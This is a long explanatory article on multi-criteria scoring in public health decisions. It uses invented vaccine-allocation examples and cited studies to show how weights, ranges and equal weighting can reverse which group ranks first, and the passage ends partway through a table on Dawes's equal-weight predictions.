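# Multi-criteria scoring in public health decisions: how weights and equal weighting determine which group ranks first

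## How does a committee turn several criteria into one ranking?

In multi-criteria scoring, a committee rates each option on several criteria, decides how much each criterion should matter, and combines the ratings into one ranking. Health authorities use it to choose which vaccine to introduce next, which regions should receive it first, which treatments a public insurer should cover and which patients should move up a waiting list for surgery. It belongs to a family of techniques called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions. Thokala, Devlin and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making*, describe health care as slow to adopt MCDA compared with fields such as transport, energy and defence.

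An *option* is anything the committee ranks, such as a population group, a vaccine, a patient or a district. A *criterion* is something the committee rates each option on, such as deaths averted or ease of delivery.

### Why committees use several criteria

A committee that cared only about deaths could rank the options by the estimated number of deaths each would avert. Members usually also care about other things, such as whether clinics can deliver the vaccine in time or whether the benefit reaches people who are already worse off. Thokala and colleagues describe health planners on the Isle of Wight in England who compared 21 interventions on health gains, reductions in health inequality, and operational and political feasibility.

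Each of these concerns has its own unit, or none. The World Health Organization's *Country-led Assessment for Prioritization in Immunization (CAPACITI) Decision-support framework* (2020), a manual for countries choosing between vaccines, expresses budget impact in US dollars over five years, safety as the rate of severe adverse events after vaccination, and ease of administration as an expert opinion. A committee can't add these three together directly. Thokala and colleagues compare the solution to setting exchange rates, since euros, dollars and pounds all measure value but a person needs a rate before adding them. Traders set the rate between the euro and the dollar, but no market sets one between a death averted and a fairer distribution of vaccine, so the committee has to set it.

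### Advisory committees and the force of their advice

Many countries have a national immunisation technical advisory group (NITAG). *The CAPACITI decision-support tool for national immunisation programmes* (Botwright, Giersing and Meltzer, 2021) describes a NITAG as an independent body that advises the immunisation programme. It makes recommendations to the health ministry, which makes the decision. In one of WHO's examples, a committee leaves "political will" off its list of criteria because its job is to give the ministry an independent view.

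The American counterpart is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which dates from 1964 and advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. ACIP reviews evidence in public, votes, and sends its recommendations to the CDC director. Most of a vote's effect depends on the CDC adopting the recommendation. An adopted recommendation affects immunisation schedules, insurance coverage and Vaccines for Children, a federal programme that pays for children's vaccines, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Since 1993 ACIP has also had the authority to decide which vaccines that programme covers.

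On 16 March 2026 a federal judge blocked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment of 13 members to ACIP, and the committee had not met again by 6 October, when an appeals court heard the government's challenge (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). A new charter in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines, and the health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December.

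### The steps of a scoring exercise

Committees everywhere use much the same steps, though the order varies and they often go back to an earlier one.

Staff first list the options. WHO advises a shortlist of two to five, with a written reason for each exclusion. The committee then chooses its criteria. WHO recommends no more than eight, because members lose track of a longer list. It also recommends dropping any criterion on which the options do not differ. Even an important criterion such as safety may not help the committee choose if every vaccine on the shortlist has already passed WHO's quality review. WHO warns against overlapping criteria, because the committee then counts one concern twice. Several criteria may share a heading, or *domain*. Botwright and colleagues suggest four domains for vaccine decisions: health impact, economic impact and sustainability, operational factors, and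 social and ethical factors.

Next, before anyone scores the options, a technical team gathers the facts in a *performance matrix*, a table that gives raw figures or a short description for each option on each criterion.

A *score* is the number or symbol an option receives on one criterion. Scoring converts the raw figures to a common scale, often 0 to 100. The committee sets a *range* for each criterion, from the worst level, which scores 0, to the best, which scores 100. It must also decide how to score the levels in between. A straight line is the simplest rule, but Thokala and colleagues want equal steps in score to carry equal value, and a straight line does not always achieve this. In their worked example, a rise from 0.15 to 0.23 units on one criterion earns 10 points, while an equal rise from 0.55 to 0.63 earns only 5, because the scorers value an improvement more when the starting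 level is poor. An analyst can trace such a curve by asking the scorers for its midpoint, the level at which the move up from the worst is worth as much as the remaining move to the best.

Other scales are much coarser. In one WHO example, a vaccine scores 0 points for efficacy below 50%, 1 point for 50 to 80%, 2 for 80 to 95% and 3 above that. A vaccine with 79% efficacy then scores the same as one with 51%, but a point less than one with 81%. WHO concedes that there is "no correct way to set up a scoring scale".

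A committee therefore makes judgements before it sets any weights. Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues (2019) score imaginary treatments by the age of the patients in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies*, a guide for the bodies that advise governments on which treatments to fund. Treatments for children under 15 get 100 points, treatments for all ages get 50, and treatments for people of 15 and over get 0. The patients' ages are facts, but assigning points to them in this way expresses a preference for treating the young.

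A *weight* is the number by which the committee multiplies the scores on one criterion. WHO's default scale runs from 1 for the least important criteria to 5 for the most important, and a committee may give all criteria the same weight. It may choose the weights through discussion or one of several structured methods. Analysts usually divide each weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1. For example, weights of 5 and 2 become roughly 0.71 and 0.29. This does not change the ranking of the options.

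The committee can now calculate a *weighted sum* for each option. For an option *a* with scores on *n* criteria,

V(a) = w1·s1(a) + w2·s2(a) + ... + wn·sn(a)

where s1(a) is the option's score on the first criterion and w1 is that criterion's weight. The option with the highest V comes first. Adding in this way assumes that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another, at a rate that the weights fix.

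### A small example

Suppose a health district has too little influenza vaccine and must choose between housebound older adults and schoolchildren. It uses two criteria, deaths averted and feasibility, and measures feasibility by the share of the group that nurses could reach within a month. The range is 0 to 20 per 10,000 doses for deaths averted and 40% to 90% for feasibility. The table below uses invented figures and straight-line scoring.

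| Group | Deaths averted per 10,000 doses | Score | Share within reach in a month | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housebound older adults | 16 | 80 | 50% | 20 |
| Schoolchildren | 4 | 20 | 85% | 90 |

The district gives deaths averted a weight of 0.6 and feasibility a weight of 0.4. Older adults score (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 20) = 56 and schoolchildren score (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 90) = 48, so older adults go first.

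The district could also consider university students, with 3 deaths averted and 75% within reach, for scores of 15 and 70. Schoolchildren score higher than university students on both criteria. One option *dominates* another when it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, so the district can rank schoolchildren above university students without discussing weights. Older adults and schoolchildren each lead on one criterion, so their order depends on the weights.

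### Three forms of scoring in public health

Public health bodies differ in how far they combine ratings into a score. Some only list the ratings in a table, with no total. They usually do this in an evidence-to-recommendations framework, which ACIP and many NITAGs use, typically to compare one intervention with one alternative. ACIP's version has domains for benefits and harms, the importance of the public health problem, values, acceptability, resource use, equity and feasibility.

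On 23 November 2020 ACIP went through part of such a table for COVID-19 vaccines and also discussed which population groups should get the first doses. The minutes, CDC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2020), give a judgement in words for each domain. The judgement was "yes" on whether the disease was a public health problem and "probably yes" on feasibility. It was "probably reduced/probably increased" on equity, because a vaccine that needed ultra-cold storage would be harder to get to everyone than one that didn't. The minutes contain no sum of these judgements, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated one from them.

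Baltussen and colleagues call this form qualitative MCDA. They credit it with keeping a committee focused on stated criteria and the evidence for them. They also note that members have to hold many comparisons in their heads, that forceful members can dominate, and that a committee may treat the same criterion as important in one case and minor in the next. Each member still weights the criteria implicitly when there is no total score, but an outsider cannot look up those weights or recalculate the result with different ones. A committee can add structure by applying the criteria in sequence. In a WHO example, it first removes every option that fails a cost-effectiveness threshold of US$20,000, then compares the rest on budget impact, and finally considers the other criteria for the top options.

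A formal multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) has explicit weights and a total for each option. Baltussen and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of MCDA for funding decisions, published between 1990 and 2018, and found that 35 took this form. Explicit weights make the comparison easier for members and harder for one outspoken member to steer, and the public can inspect them. The committee is supposed to start its discussion from the totals, so that members can raise whatever the criteria missed. Only 10 of the 35 studies reported such a discussion, and it changed the order in 3 of them. Baltussen and colleagues suggest that members may have agreed with the totals or may simply have relied on them. Simply relying on them would be a concern, because the weights would then determine the ranking without the committee's own judgment.

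Points formulas apply the same arithmetic to individual people. New Zealand uses them to order waiting lists for non-emergency surgery. Thokala and colleagues describe how working groups of clinical leaders, consulting patient groups and other clinicians, drew up a points system for heart bypass operations first, then for hip and knee replacements, cataract surgery and other procedures. They split each criterion into two or more categories and assigned points to each category, so the points combine score and weight in a single number. A patient's total points determine their place relative to everyone else. Some organ allocation systems work similarly.

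By design, no committee reconsiders each patient's total, because the designers want to keep personal favour and prejudice out of the queue. But this also means that a doubtful judgement in the points applies to every later patient, with no further discussion in which somebody could catch it.

### What the facts leave open

A ranking can change because the evidence changes, and few people would object to that. In the worked example from Thokala and colleagues, the first of two unnamed alternatives leads by 58.25 to 55.55. When a second source gives a better figure for the other alternative on one criterion, that alternative's total rises to 59.75 and it takes the lead.

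The ranking in the influenza example can change without any new evidence. If the district gives each criterion a weight of 0.5, older adults total 50 and schoolchildren 55, so schoolchildren move into first place. A *reversal* occurs when two options swap places while the facts about them stay the same. Because the example is invented, it can only show that reversals are possible. For real committees, the question is how much of the ranking comes from the facts and how much from the combining rule, which includes the criteria, ranges and weights that members chose and their decision to add the weighted scores.

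## When can a change of weights change which group comes first?

In the influenza example, older adults came first when deaths averted had a weight of 0.6, and schoolchildren came first when the weight was 0.5. The two groups tie at a weight between these values, which we can calculate with simple algebra.

### The threshold between two options

Suppose option A scores higher on the first criterion and option B scores higher on the second. The difference between their weighted sums is

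V(A) − V(B) = w1 × (A's lead on criterion 1) − w2 × (B's lead on criterion 2)

A comes first when this difference is positive, which happens exactly when

w1 / w2 > (B's lead on criterion 2) / (A's lead on criterion 1)

Older adults lead by 60 points on deaths averted (80 against 20), and schoolchildren lead by 70 points on feasibility (90 against 20). Older adults therefore come first when the weight on deaths averted is more than 70/60 (about 1.17) times the weight on feasibility. If the weights sum to 1, deaths averted needs a weight above 7/13, or about 0.54. Two members who wanted weights of 0.53 and 0.55 would vaccinate different groups first, even though their weights differ by only 0.02.

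The threshold depends only on the leads, so giving both groups five extra points on feasibility would raise both totals without changing the threshold. But the leads are in points, so a committee that chose different ranges would get a different threshold.

With more criteria, A beats B when A's leads, each multiplied by its weight, add up to more than B's. Analysts often ask how far one weight would have to move to reverse the order if the others stayed the same. To calculate this, *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks retired American coal sites as places for fusion plants, divides the gap between the two totals by the difference between the two options' scores on that criterion. In the influenza example, the gap is 8 points and the difference on deaths averted is 60, so the weight has to fall by about 0.13, from 0.60 to about 0.47, while feasibility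 stays at 0.40. These weights no longer sum to 1, but only their ratio affects the ranking. If the necessary cut is larger than the weight, no change to that weight alone can reverse the order.

In *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine*, a combination treatment for rheumatoid arthritis scored higher than sinomenine alone when benefits had 60% of the weight. The order changed once that weight fell below 40%. The analysts called the result stable because the weight had to move by 20 percentage points. That is reasonable if nobody involved would put the weight on benefits below 40%, but calculating the threshold doesn't show whether sensible people would choose weights on both sides of it.

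### What a change of weights cannot do

A dominated option, such as the university students in the influenza example, can at best tie with the option that dominates it, and only if the committee gives zero weight to every criterion on which the two differ. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that, for any number of criteria, weights that put a dominated option first also put the dominating option first.

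A criterion on which all options tie does not affect the order, however heavy its weight, because it adds the same amount to every total. Suppose the district adds safety as a third criterion, both groups score 90 on it, and the committee gives it a weight of 0.8. The other weights shrink in proportion, to 0.12 for deaths averted and 0.08 for feasibility. Older adults now total 83.2 and schoolchildren 81.6, so the order is unchanged, but the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 1.6. The gap shrank because the other two criteria lost weight, so it is not evidence that the groups are nearly equal. Safety did not decide the order either, although it supplied 72 points of each total.

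Giving weight to safety can still change which group comes first, because the other weights must fall to make room for it. If the committee gives safety 0.2 and takes all of it from deaths averted, the weights become 0.4 for deaths averted, 0.4 for feasibility and 0.2 for safety, and schoolchildren win by 62 to 58. Safety still favours neither group, but the order reverses because deaths averted now weighs the same as feasibility, and it would need to weigh 1.17 times as much to prevent this. This is a good reason to follow WHO's advice and drop criteria on which the options do not differ.

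### Three options

A third option can change the result of equal weighting. In the invented example below, w is the weight on the first criterion and 1 − w is the weight on the second.

| Option | Scores | Total | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (90, 20) | 20 + 70w | 41 | 55 | 69 |
| B | (60, 60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | (20, 90) | 90 − 70w | 69 | 55 | 41 |

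A's total exceeds 60 when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. C's total exceeds 60 when w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. B comes first when w is between those two values, a range that includes equal weights. If only A and C were compared, the lead would change at w = 0.5, but B beats both at that weight.

If B's scores drop to (50, 50), its total is 50 under any weights, and at equal weights it falls from first place to last. No option dominates B, since A is worse on the second criterion and C is worse on the first. But no weights put B first, because A scores more than 50 whenever w is above 3/7, C scores more than 50 whenever w is below 4/7, and every possible w meets at least one of these conditions.

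The reason is easier to see on a graph, with the first criterion on the horizontal axis, the second on the vertical, and each option marked as a point. A rubber band stretched around the points encloses their *convex hull*, which contains every possible mix of the options. The straight line from A to C passes through (55, 55), the half-and-half mix of the two. B lies above this line if it is at (60, 60) and below it if it is at (50, 50).

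All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the first option the line touches as it moves in from the top right, where both scores are high. An option behind the edge between A and C can't rank first, because a line with any permitted slope touches A or C before reaching it.

Specialists call an option *supported* if some set of weights puts it first. A weighted sum can find only supported options, so it may miss others that no single option dominates (*ParetoChat*, 2026, appendix). Alves and Costa (2016) describe an unsupported option as one that a mix of other options dominates. B is unsupported here because an equal mix of A and C scores 55 on both criteria, while B scores 50.

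If the district can give half the doses to group A and half to group C, and the benefits divide in proportion, the mix is better than B and B should lose. If the district has to choose a single vaccine or clinic site, it can't mix the options. A committee unwilling to accept a score of 20 on any criterion would then have a good reason to choose B, and no weights could express that reason.

B can never come first with the original scores, but it could if the committee converted the same facts into scores differently. Suppose the committee thinks that improvements matter more when the starting level is poor, and replaces each score with ten times its square root. A becomes roughly (95, 45), B (71, 71) and C (45, 95). B then comes first for values of w between about 0.48 and 0.52.

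There are also borderline cases, which *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) calls weakly supported. For example, with a third criterion, A might score (90, 20, 80), C (20, 90, 80) and B (55, 55, 40). B ties for first if the first two criteria have equal weight and the third has none, but any positive weight on the third puts B behind A or C.

### Regions of weights

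With two criteria, the possible weights form a line from 0 to 1, divided into stretches where different options win. With three criteria, they form a triangle. Each corner represents all the weight on one criterion, and the centre represents equal weights. Any two options tie along a straight line across the triangle, unless one is ahead at every point. These lines divide the triangle into regions, one for each option that can win. The same happens with four or more criteria, though the regions are hard to draw.

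Bachtler proves that each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. So if two committee members choose different weights and both find that A comes first, A also comes first under any compromise between their weights. If the members can agree only on a lowest and a highest value for each weight, they need to check only the extreme combinations, because an option that comes first at all of those also comes first everywhere in between.

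Averaging the members' weights is less safe when those weights put different groups first. In the example with B at (60, 60), a member who sets w at 0.65 ranks A first, and a member who sets it at 0.35 ranks C first. At their average of 0.5, B comes first, although neither member ranked it first. That may be a sensible outcome, since both rank B second, but they should know that the averaging produced it.

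The regions of weights that give the same complete ranking are smaller than those that give the same winner, because a swap anywhere in the list changes the ranking. With two criteria, each pair of options swaps at most once as the weight on one criterion moves from 0 to 1. Ten options make 45 pairs, so the weights can produce at most 46 complete rankings. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, show that the number of possible rankings grows steeply as criteria are added.

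### How often do new weights reverse a ranking?

Whether a change of weights changes which group comes first depends on how close the options are, how far the weights move and which part of the ranking matters. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight attributes with equal weights, then drew two million other sets of weights at random. Only ten of these reproduced the complete order. Yet the same five universities filled the top five places in 69.30% of the draws, and at least four of the five stayed there in 98.00%. In a second test, they ranked 500 universities and made small changes to equal weights. The top 100 stayed the same in only 7.05% of the draws, but on average 98.36 of the original 100 remained.

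These results could support calling the rankings either very fragile or very robust, depending on the measure used. For a health district, the right measure depends on the vaccine supply. If there are doses for only one group, a change in the ranking affects who gets vaccinated only when it changes which group comes first.

A change of weights most affects the order of options with similar scores. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of resources for 4,559 languages, multiplies each of its six weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Over 1,000 draws, the new order had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.959 for the whole list but only 0.220 within one band of similar scores, where most of the original order was lost. A high correlation across a long list is therefore weak evidence that nearly tied options,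 the ones a committee is most likely to argue about, will keep their order.

Some weights affect the ranking more than others, and those deserve the most attention. *CAPE* (2026), a system for deciding which software vulnerabilities to fix first, includes a test on 30 cases that raised and lowered each weight in turn by half. The typical ranking barely changed. But halving either of two weights pushed the agreement score below 0.90 in more than a third of the cases, which means that more than about one pair in twenty changed places.

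*Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight-loss drug rimonabant with a placebo. The research team took the weights from a questionnaire that its own members filled in. Physicians and regulators answered from a professional point of view, and statisticians stood in for the public. Rimonabant came first with the statisticians' weights, and moderate changes did not alter that. The result was less stable with the professional weights, and the team warns that small changes could alter the preferred treatment. The statisticians' weights probably lay further from the threshold at which the ranking changes. If so, calling a ranking "sensitive to the weights" means little without specifying which weights the analysts started from.

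The reasons these studies' percentages differ also apply to a committee ranking population groups for vaccination, but the percentages themselves do not, because none of the studies ranks such groups.

### The share of weights behind each option

An analyst can also start from the options and look for the weights that would put each one first. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, used this idea to build stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method meant for groups of decision makers who cannot or will not state their weights. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, traces similar ideas back to 1973.

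A computer draws a set of weights at random, calculates each group's total, records the winner and repeats this thousands of times. To draw weights for three criteria, it picks two random numbers between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 and 0.8, and uses the gaps between 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 as the weights, which gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. This makes every combination that sums to 1 equally likely. If the scores are uncertain, it draws those at random too. According to Tervonen, 9,604 repetitions are enough to estimate the share of draws each group wins to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, regardless of how many criteria there are.

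The main result is the *acceptability index*, the share of weights under which an option comes first. In the example with B at (60, 60), the shares are the lengths of the three stretches, which are 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C. With B at (50, 50), the shares are 1/2 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 for C.

The method also gives a *central weight vector*, the average of all the sets of weights that put an option first. For A in the first version of the example, this is about 0.79 on the first criterion and 0.21 on the second. A committee can compare these weights with its own priorities. A third measure, the *confidence factor*, is the chance that the option comes first at its central weights, given the uncertainty in the scores.

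*SMAA-2*, an extension that Lahdelma and Salminen published in 2001, covers every rank as well as first place. This can change which group looks best. B, at (60, 60), has the smallest share of first places but the best average rank. It comes first under only 1/7 of the weights and second under all the others, so its average rank is about 1.86, against 2.07 for A and for C.

IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* applies the method to three weight-loss drugs and a placebo, with two criteria for benefits and three for harms. With no information about the weights, sibutramine came first in 74% of 100,000 runs. The figure rose to 82% when the analysts limited each weight to a range or fixed only the order of importance, and to 83% when they used specific weights from a survey. Those survey weights never varied, so the 17% of runs in which sibutramine did not come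 first must be due entirely to uncertainty about the drugs' effects. The 74% reflects both this uncertainty and disagreement about values, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributes.

### Why the share is not the chance of being best

Writers on the method often call the share a probability. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) defines it as the probability that an option takes a given rank. This is correct if it means the probability that randomly drawn weights put the option there. It is not the probability that the option is the best choice, because weights express priorities, and a committee does not draw its priorities at random. If the district decides that its two criteria matter equally, B at (60, 60) is certain to come first, even though its share is 1/7.

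The share also depends on which weights the analyst treats as likely. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, point out that analysts generally treat all the sampled weights as equally probable, and that this need not be true. Suppose the committee agrees that w should lie between 0.4 and 0.6. B's share then rises from 1/7 to 5/7, and A's and C's shares fall to 1/7 each, although the options and their scores have not changed.

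An analyst with no information about the weights must still choose among several ways to draw them evenly, and B's share depends on that choice. If every value of w is equally likely, B's share is 14%. Chen and Jagadish instead treat every direction on the graph as equally likely, which would give B 18%. If the analyst draws each weight separately between 0 and 1 and then compares them, B gets 25%. None of these is the correct neutral answer. Tervonen adds that rescaling a criterion also changes the shares, and that adding an option can change them if the best and worst options set the ends of the scale.

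Pelegrina and Pelissari use this dependence deliberately. Their version of the method gives more influence to draws whose rankings place disadvantaged groups near the top in proportion to their numbers, which moves the shares towards options from those groups. Treating all weights alike, as the ordinary version does, is also a choice about whose priorities count, though a less explicit one.

Some medical studies treat the option with the largest share of first places as the best choice. *Efficacy and safety of neoadjuvant chemotherapy regimens for triple-negative breast cancer* compares drug combinations without any information about how patients or doctors weigh benefits against harms. When it considers tumour response together with three serious side effects, it calls one class of regimens the best choice because that class came first in 34.01% of the draws. Some other regimen came first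 in about two thirds of them, and a doctor who worried most about one of the side effects might well rank another regimen first too.

A share of zero is more informative than a share of 34%. If the scores are certain and an option has no region, it cannot come first alone under any weights, so its share is zero however the analyst draws them. Likewise, an option that comes first everywhere has a share of 1 under any method of drawing. But a simulation can also give a share of zero because the region is tiny and no draw landed in it. With few enough options, an analyst can check whether a region exists by solving the inequalities directly, as in the example with B at (50, 50).

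## What does it mean to give every criterion equal weight?

A committee that cannot agree on weights may decide to make them all equal. That decision is incomplete until the committee also sets the range for each criterion, because the scores depend on those ranges.

### Equal on which scale?

Suppose vaccinating group X averts 4 deaths per 10,000 doses, and 60% of the group would accept the vaccine. Vaccinating group Y averts 1 death per 10,000 doses, and 80% would accept it. The committee scores each criterion on a linear scale from 0 to 1 and adds the two scores.

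| Ranges | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 deaths, 0 to 100% uptake | 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 | 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00 |
| 0 to 20 deaths, 50 to 90% uptake | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80 |

Both rows use equal weights and the same facts, but they differ in how much uptake counts as much as one death averted. In the first row, 5 deaths averted count as much as 100 percentage points of uptake, so each counts as much as 20 points. In the second, 20 deaths averted count as much as 40 points, so each counts as much as 2 points. X averts three more deaths than Y, and Y has 20 points more uptake, so X ranks first whenever the committee values a death averted at more than 20/3, or about 6.7, points of uptake.

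In general, one extra unit on a criterion adds the criterion's weight divided by the width of its range. If the committee widens a range and leaves the weight alone, each unit counts for less. To keep the first row's priorities with the second row's ranges, the committee would have to multiply each weight by the same factor as its range, which is 4 for deaths and 0.4 for uptake. The same priorities would then appear as weights of 10 to 1. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) gives the underlying rule that weights must be proportional to the relative value of a unit change on each scale. In swing weighting, a method for setting weights, the question put to members includes the ranges.

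Both pairs of ranges are valid, since one covers every possible level of uptake and the other covers the levels a planner might expect. But a committee that announces equal weights without its ranges has not said how much it values a death averted.

### An index built from raw figures

Adding raw figures also sets how much of one measure offsets a given amount of another, usually without anyone having chosen it. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranks American neighbourhoods by disadvantage. Singh, who published it in 2003, multiplied 17 census measures, such as poverty, schooling, unemployment and home values, by coefficients and added the results. Ignoring signs, the coefficients all lie between about 0.05 and 0.10, so the weights are not far from equal. The coefficients apply to *standardised* measures, which an analyst calculates by subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its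 standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread. This makes dollars and percentages comparable.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin publish a newer version of the index on the Neighborhood Atlas website. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, found that this version multiplies the coefficients by raw figures. In one example, a median home value of $96,800 contributes about 6,660 points, while the share of people on low incomes, 0.41, contributes 0.04 points despite its larger coefficient. Home value and household income together supply 98.8% of the total, and the 13 measures that are not in dollars supply less than 0.01%.

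A criterion can hold a large share of the points without having a large effect on the order, as safety did in the influenza example. Petterson's second test is therefore more convincing. An index made from home value and income alone reproduced the published ranking almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.999995. When Petterson standardised all 17 measures before combining them, the correlation with the published ranking was only 0.72.

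The difference affects Medicare payments. One programme makes larger advance payments to groups of doctors and hospitals whose patients live in areas at or above the 85th percentile of the index. Earlier critics had found that no neighbourhood in Washington, DC, would qualify, but with standardised measures, 85 of its 532 would. The share of neighbourhoods that qualify rises from 1.5% to 16.0% in California and falls from 30% to 13.2% in Kansas.

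Readers cannot tell from the coefficients how much each item affects the Neighborhood Atlas ranking. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* (2023) describes poverty, income and education as the most heavily weighted items. These three do have the largest coefficients, but only income is also among the items that affect the ranking most.

A few months before Petterson's paper, the index's makers answered earlier critics in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* (Powell, Sheehy and Kind, 2023). They dismissed the criticism as opinion that came without a well-tested alternative, and pointed to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles that used the index. Petterson replied that almost any decent measure of deprivation correlates with ill health. The Census Bureau (2026) has since compared eight area measures and found that all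 of them predicted health outcomes to some degree, so a long record of such correlations is weak evidence that the index combines its 17 measures properly.

The makers' demand for an alternative was reasonable, and one now exists. In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) standardised the measures, updated several definitions and recalculated the coefficients. Their index differs from the Neighborhood Atlas version by at least 20 percentile points in 26.2% of neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, their index explains about 6 percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy, though some of that gain may come from changes other than standardisation. They report that the Neighborhood Atlas version remains uncorrected.

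### When a new option reverses two others

Standardising removes the units, but it uses the average and spread of the options on the list, so each option's score depends on what else is listed. The same is true when a committee gives 0 to the worst option on the list and 1 to the best, which is a common way to set ranges.

If only X and Y are on the list, they tie under this rule. X scores 1 on deaths and 0 on uptake, and Y scores 0 on deaths and 1 on uptake, so equal weights give them the same total. They would still tie if X averted 400 deaths.

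Now add group W, which averts no deaths and has 70% uptake, and then group V, which averts no deaths and has 20% uptake.

| Groups on the list | X | Y | W | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| X, Y, W | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | |
| X, Y, W, V | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Every other group dominates V, but V's low uptake widens the uptake range from 20 points to 60. This cuts the value of Y's lead on uptake to a third, and X overtakes Y. The staff who decide whether to shortlist V therefore also decide between X and Y, perhaps without knowing it. The committee can prevent this by fixing the ranges before it lists the options. It could also triple the weight on uptake when the range triples, which restores Y's lead of 0.25 over X.

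The best-known case concerns Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. Members compare options two at a time and judge how many times better one is than the other. The method turns these ratios into shares that sum to 1 on each criterion. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) showed that adding a copy of an existing option can reverse the order of others.

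Adding a copy of one option can change which option ranks first, even when the criteria keep equal weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that option B is three times as good as A on one criterion and A is four times as good as B on another. Each option's score is the sum of its shares of the two criterion totals. A's shares are 1/4 and 4/5 and B's are 3/4 and 1/5, so A leads by 1.05 to 0.95. If an identical option, A2, is added, the shares on the first criterion become 1/5 for A, 1/5 for A2 and 3/5 for B. On the second they become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. B now leads by 0.71 to 0.64, because A splits its large share on the second criterion with A2.

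Belton and Gear proposed a different scale, on which the best option on each criterion scores 1. In this example, A then leads by 1.33 to 1.25, with or without the copy. Saaty and Vargas responded with a counterexample. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) treats this exchange as the start of the debate about such reversals. Adding a copy doesn't change the new scale, but adding an option that beats the previous best on a criterion does. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes the reversals to rescaling the scores without adjusting the weights, and proposes linking the two.

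Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella describe these reversals as a clear breach of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on a third. Defenders of Saaty's method reply that some reversals are legitimate, because a thing can lose value when it stops being scarce. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals limit the situations the method suits but do not invalidate it. Scarcity is a poor defence for the vaccine example, because vaccinating X averts four deaths per 10,000 doses however many other groups are on the list.

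### Adding up plus signs

Some committees rate each option +, ++ or +++ on each criterion and then count the plus signs, which is the same as scoring the ratings 1, 2 and 3 and adding them up. The ratings give only an order, so counting them assumes that the step from + to ++ is worth the same as the step from ++ to +++, and that a step on one criterion is worth the same as a step on any other.

Take two options rated on three equally weighted criteria:

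| Option | Ratings | Total with 1, 2, 3 | Total with 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +++, +, + | 5 | 7 |
| Q | ++, ++, ++ | 6 | 6 |

Q ranks first if the step from + to ++ is worth the same as the step from ++ to +++. P ranks first if the upper step is worth more than twice the lower one, which could easily be the case. For example, + might stand for about 1 death averted, ++ for about 2 and +++ for about 10.

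A committee can check whether the order depends on the spacing, meaning the numerical gaps between ratings, without choosing any numbers. For each option, it counts the ratings of ++ or better, and then the ratings of +++. If the criteria have equal weight and the same spacing, an option that is ahead on one count and not behind on the other ranks higher with any spacing. Here Q leads by 3 to 1 on the first count and P leads by 1 to 0 on the second, so the order depends on the spacing.

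### Why equal weights predict well

Psychologists have found that equal weights work well for predicting a known outcome, such as a student's grades, from several measurements. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies of such predictions. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan compared human judges with weighted sums on five of these prediction problems. For each problem, they built 10,000 sums with random weights, fixing only the direction of each measurement so that, for example, a higher test score always raised the prediction.

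The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome. The regression column uses weights that statisticians fitted to one set of cases and then tested on others.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
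| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
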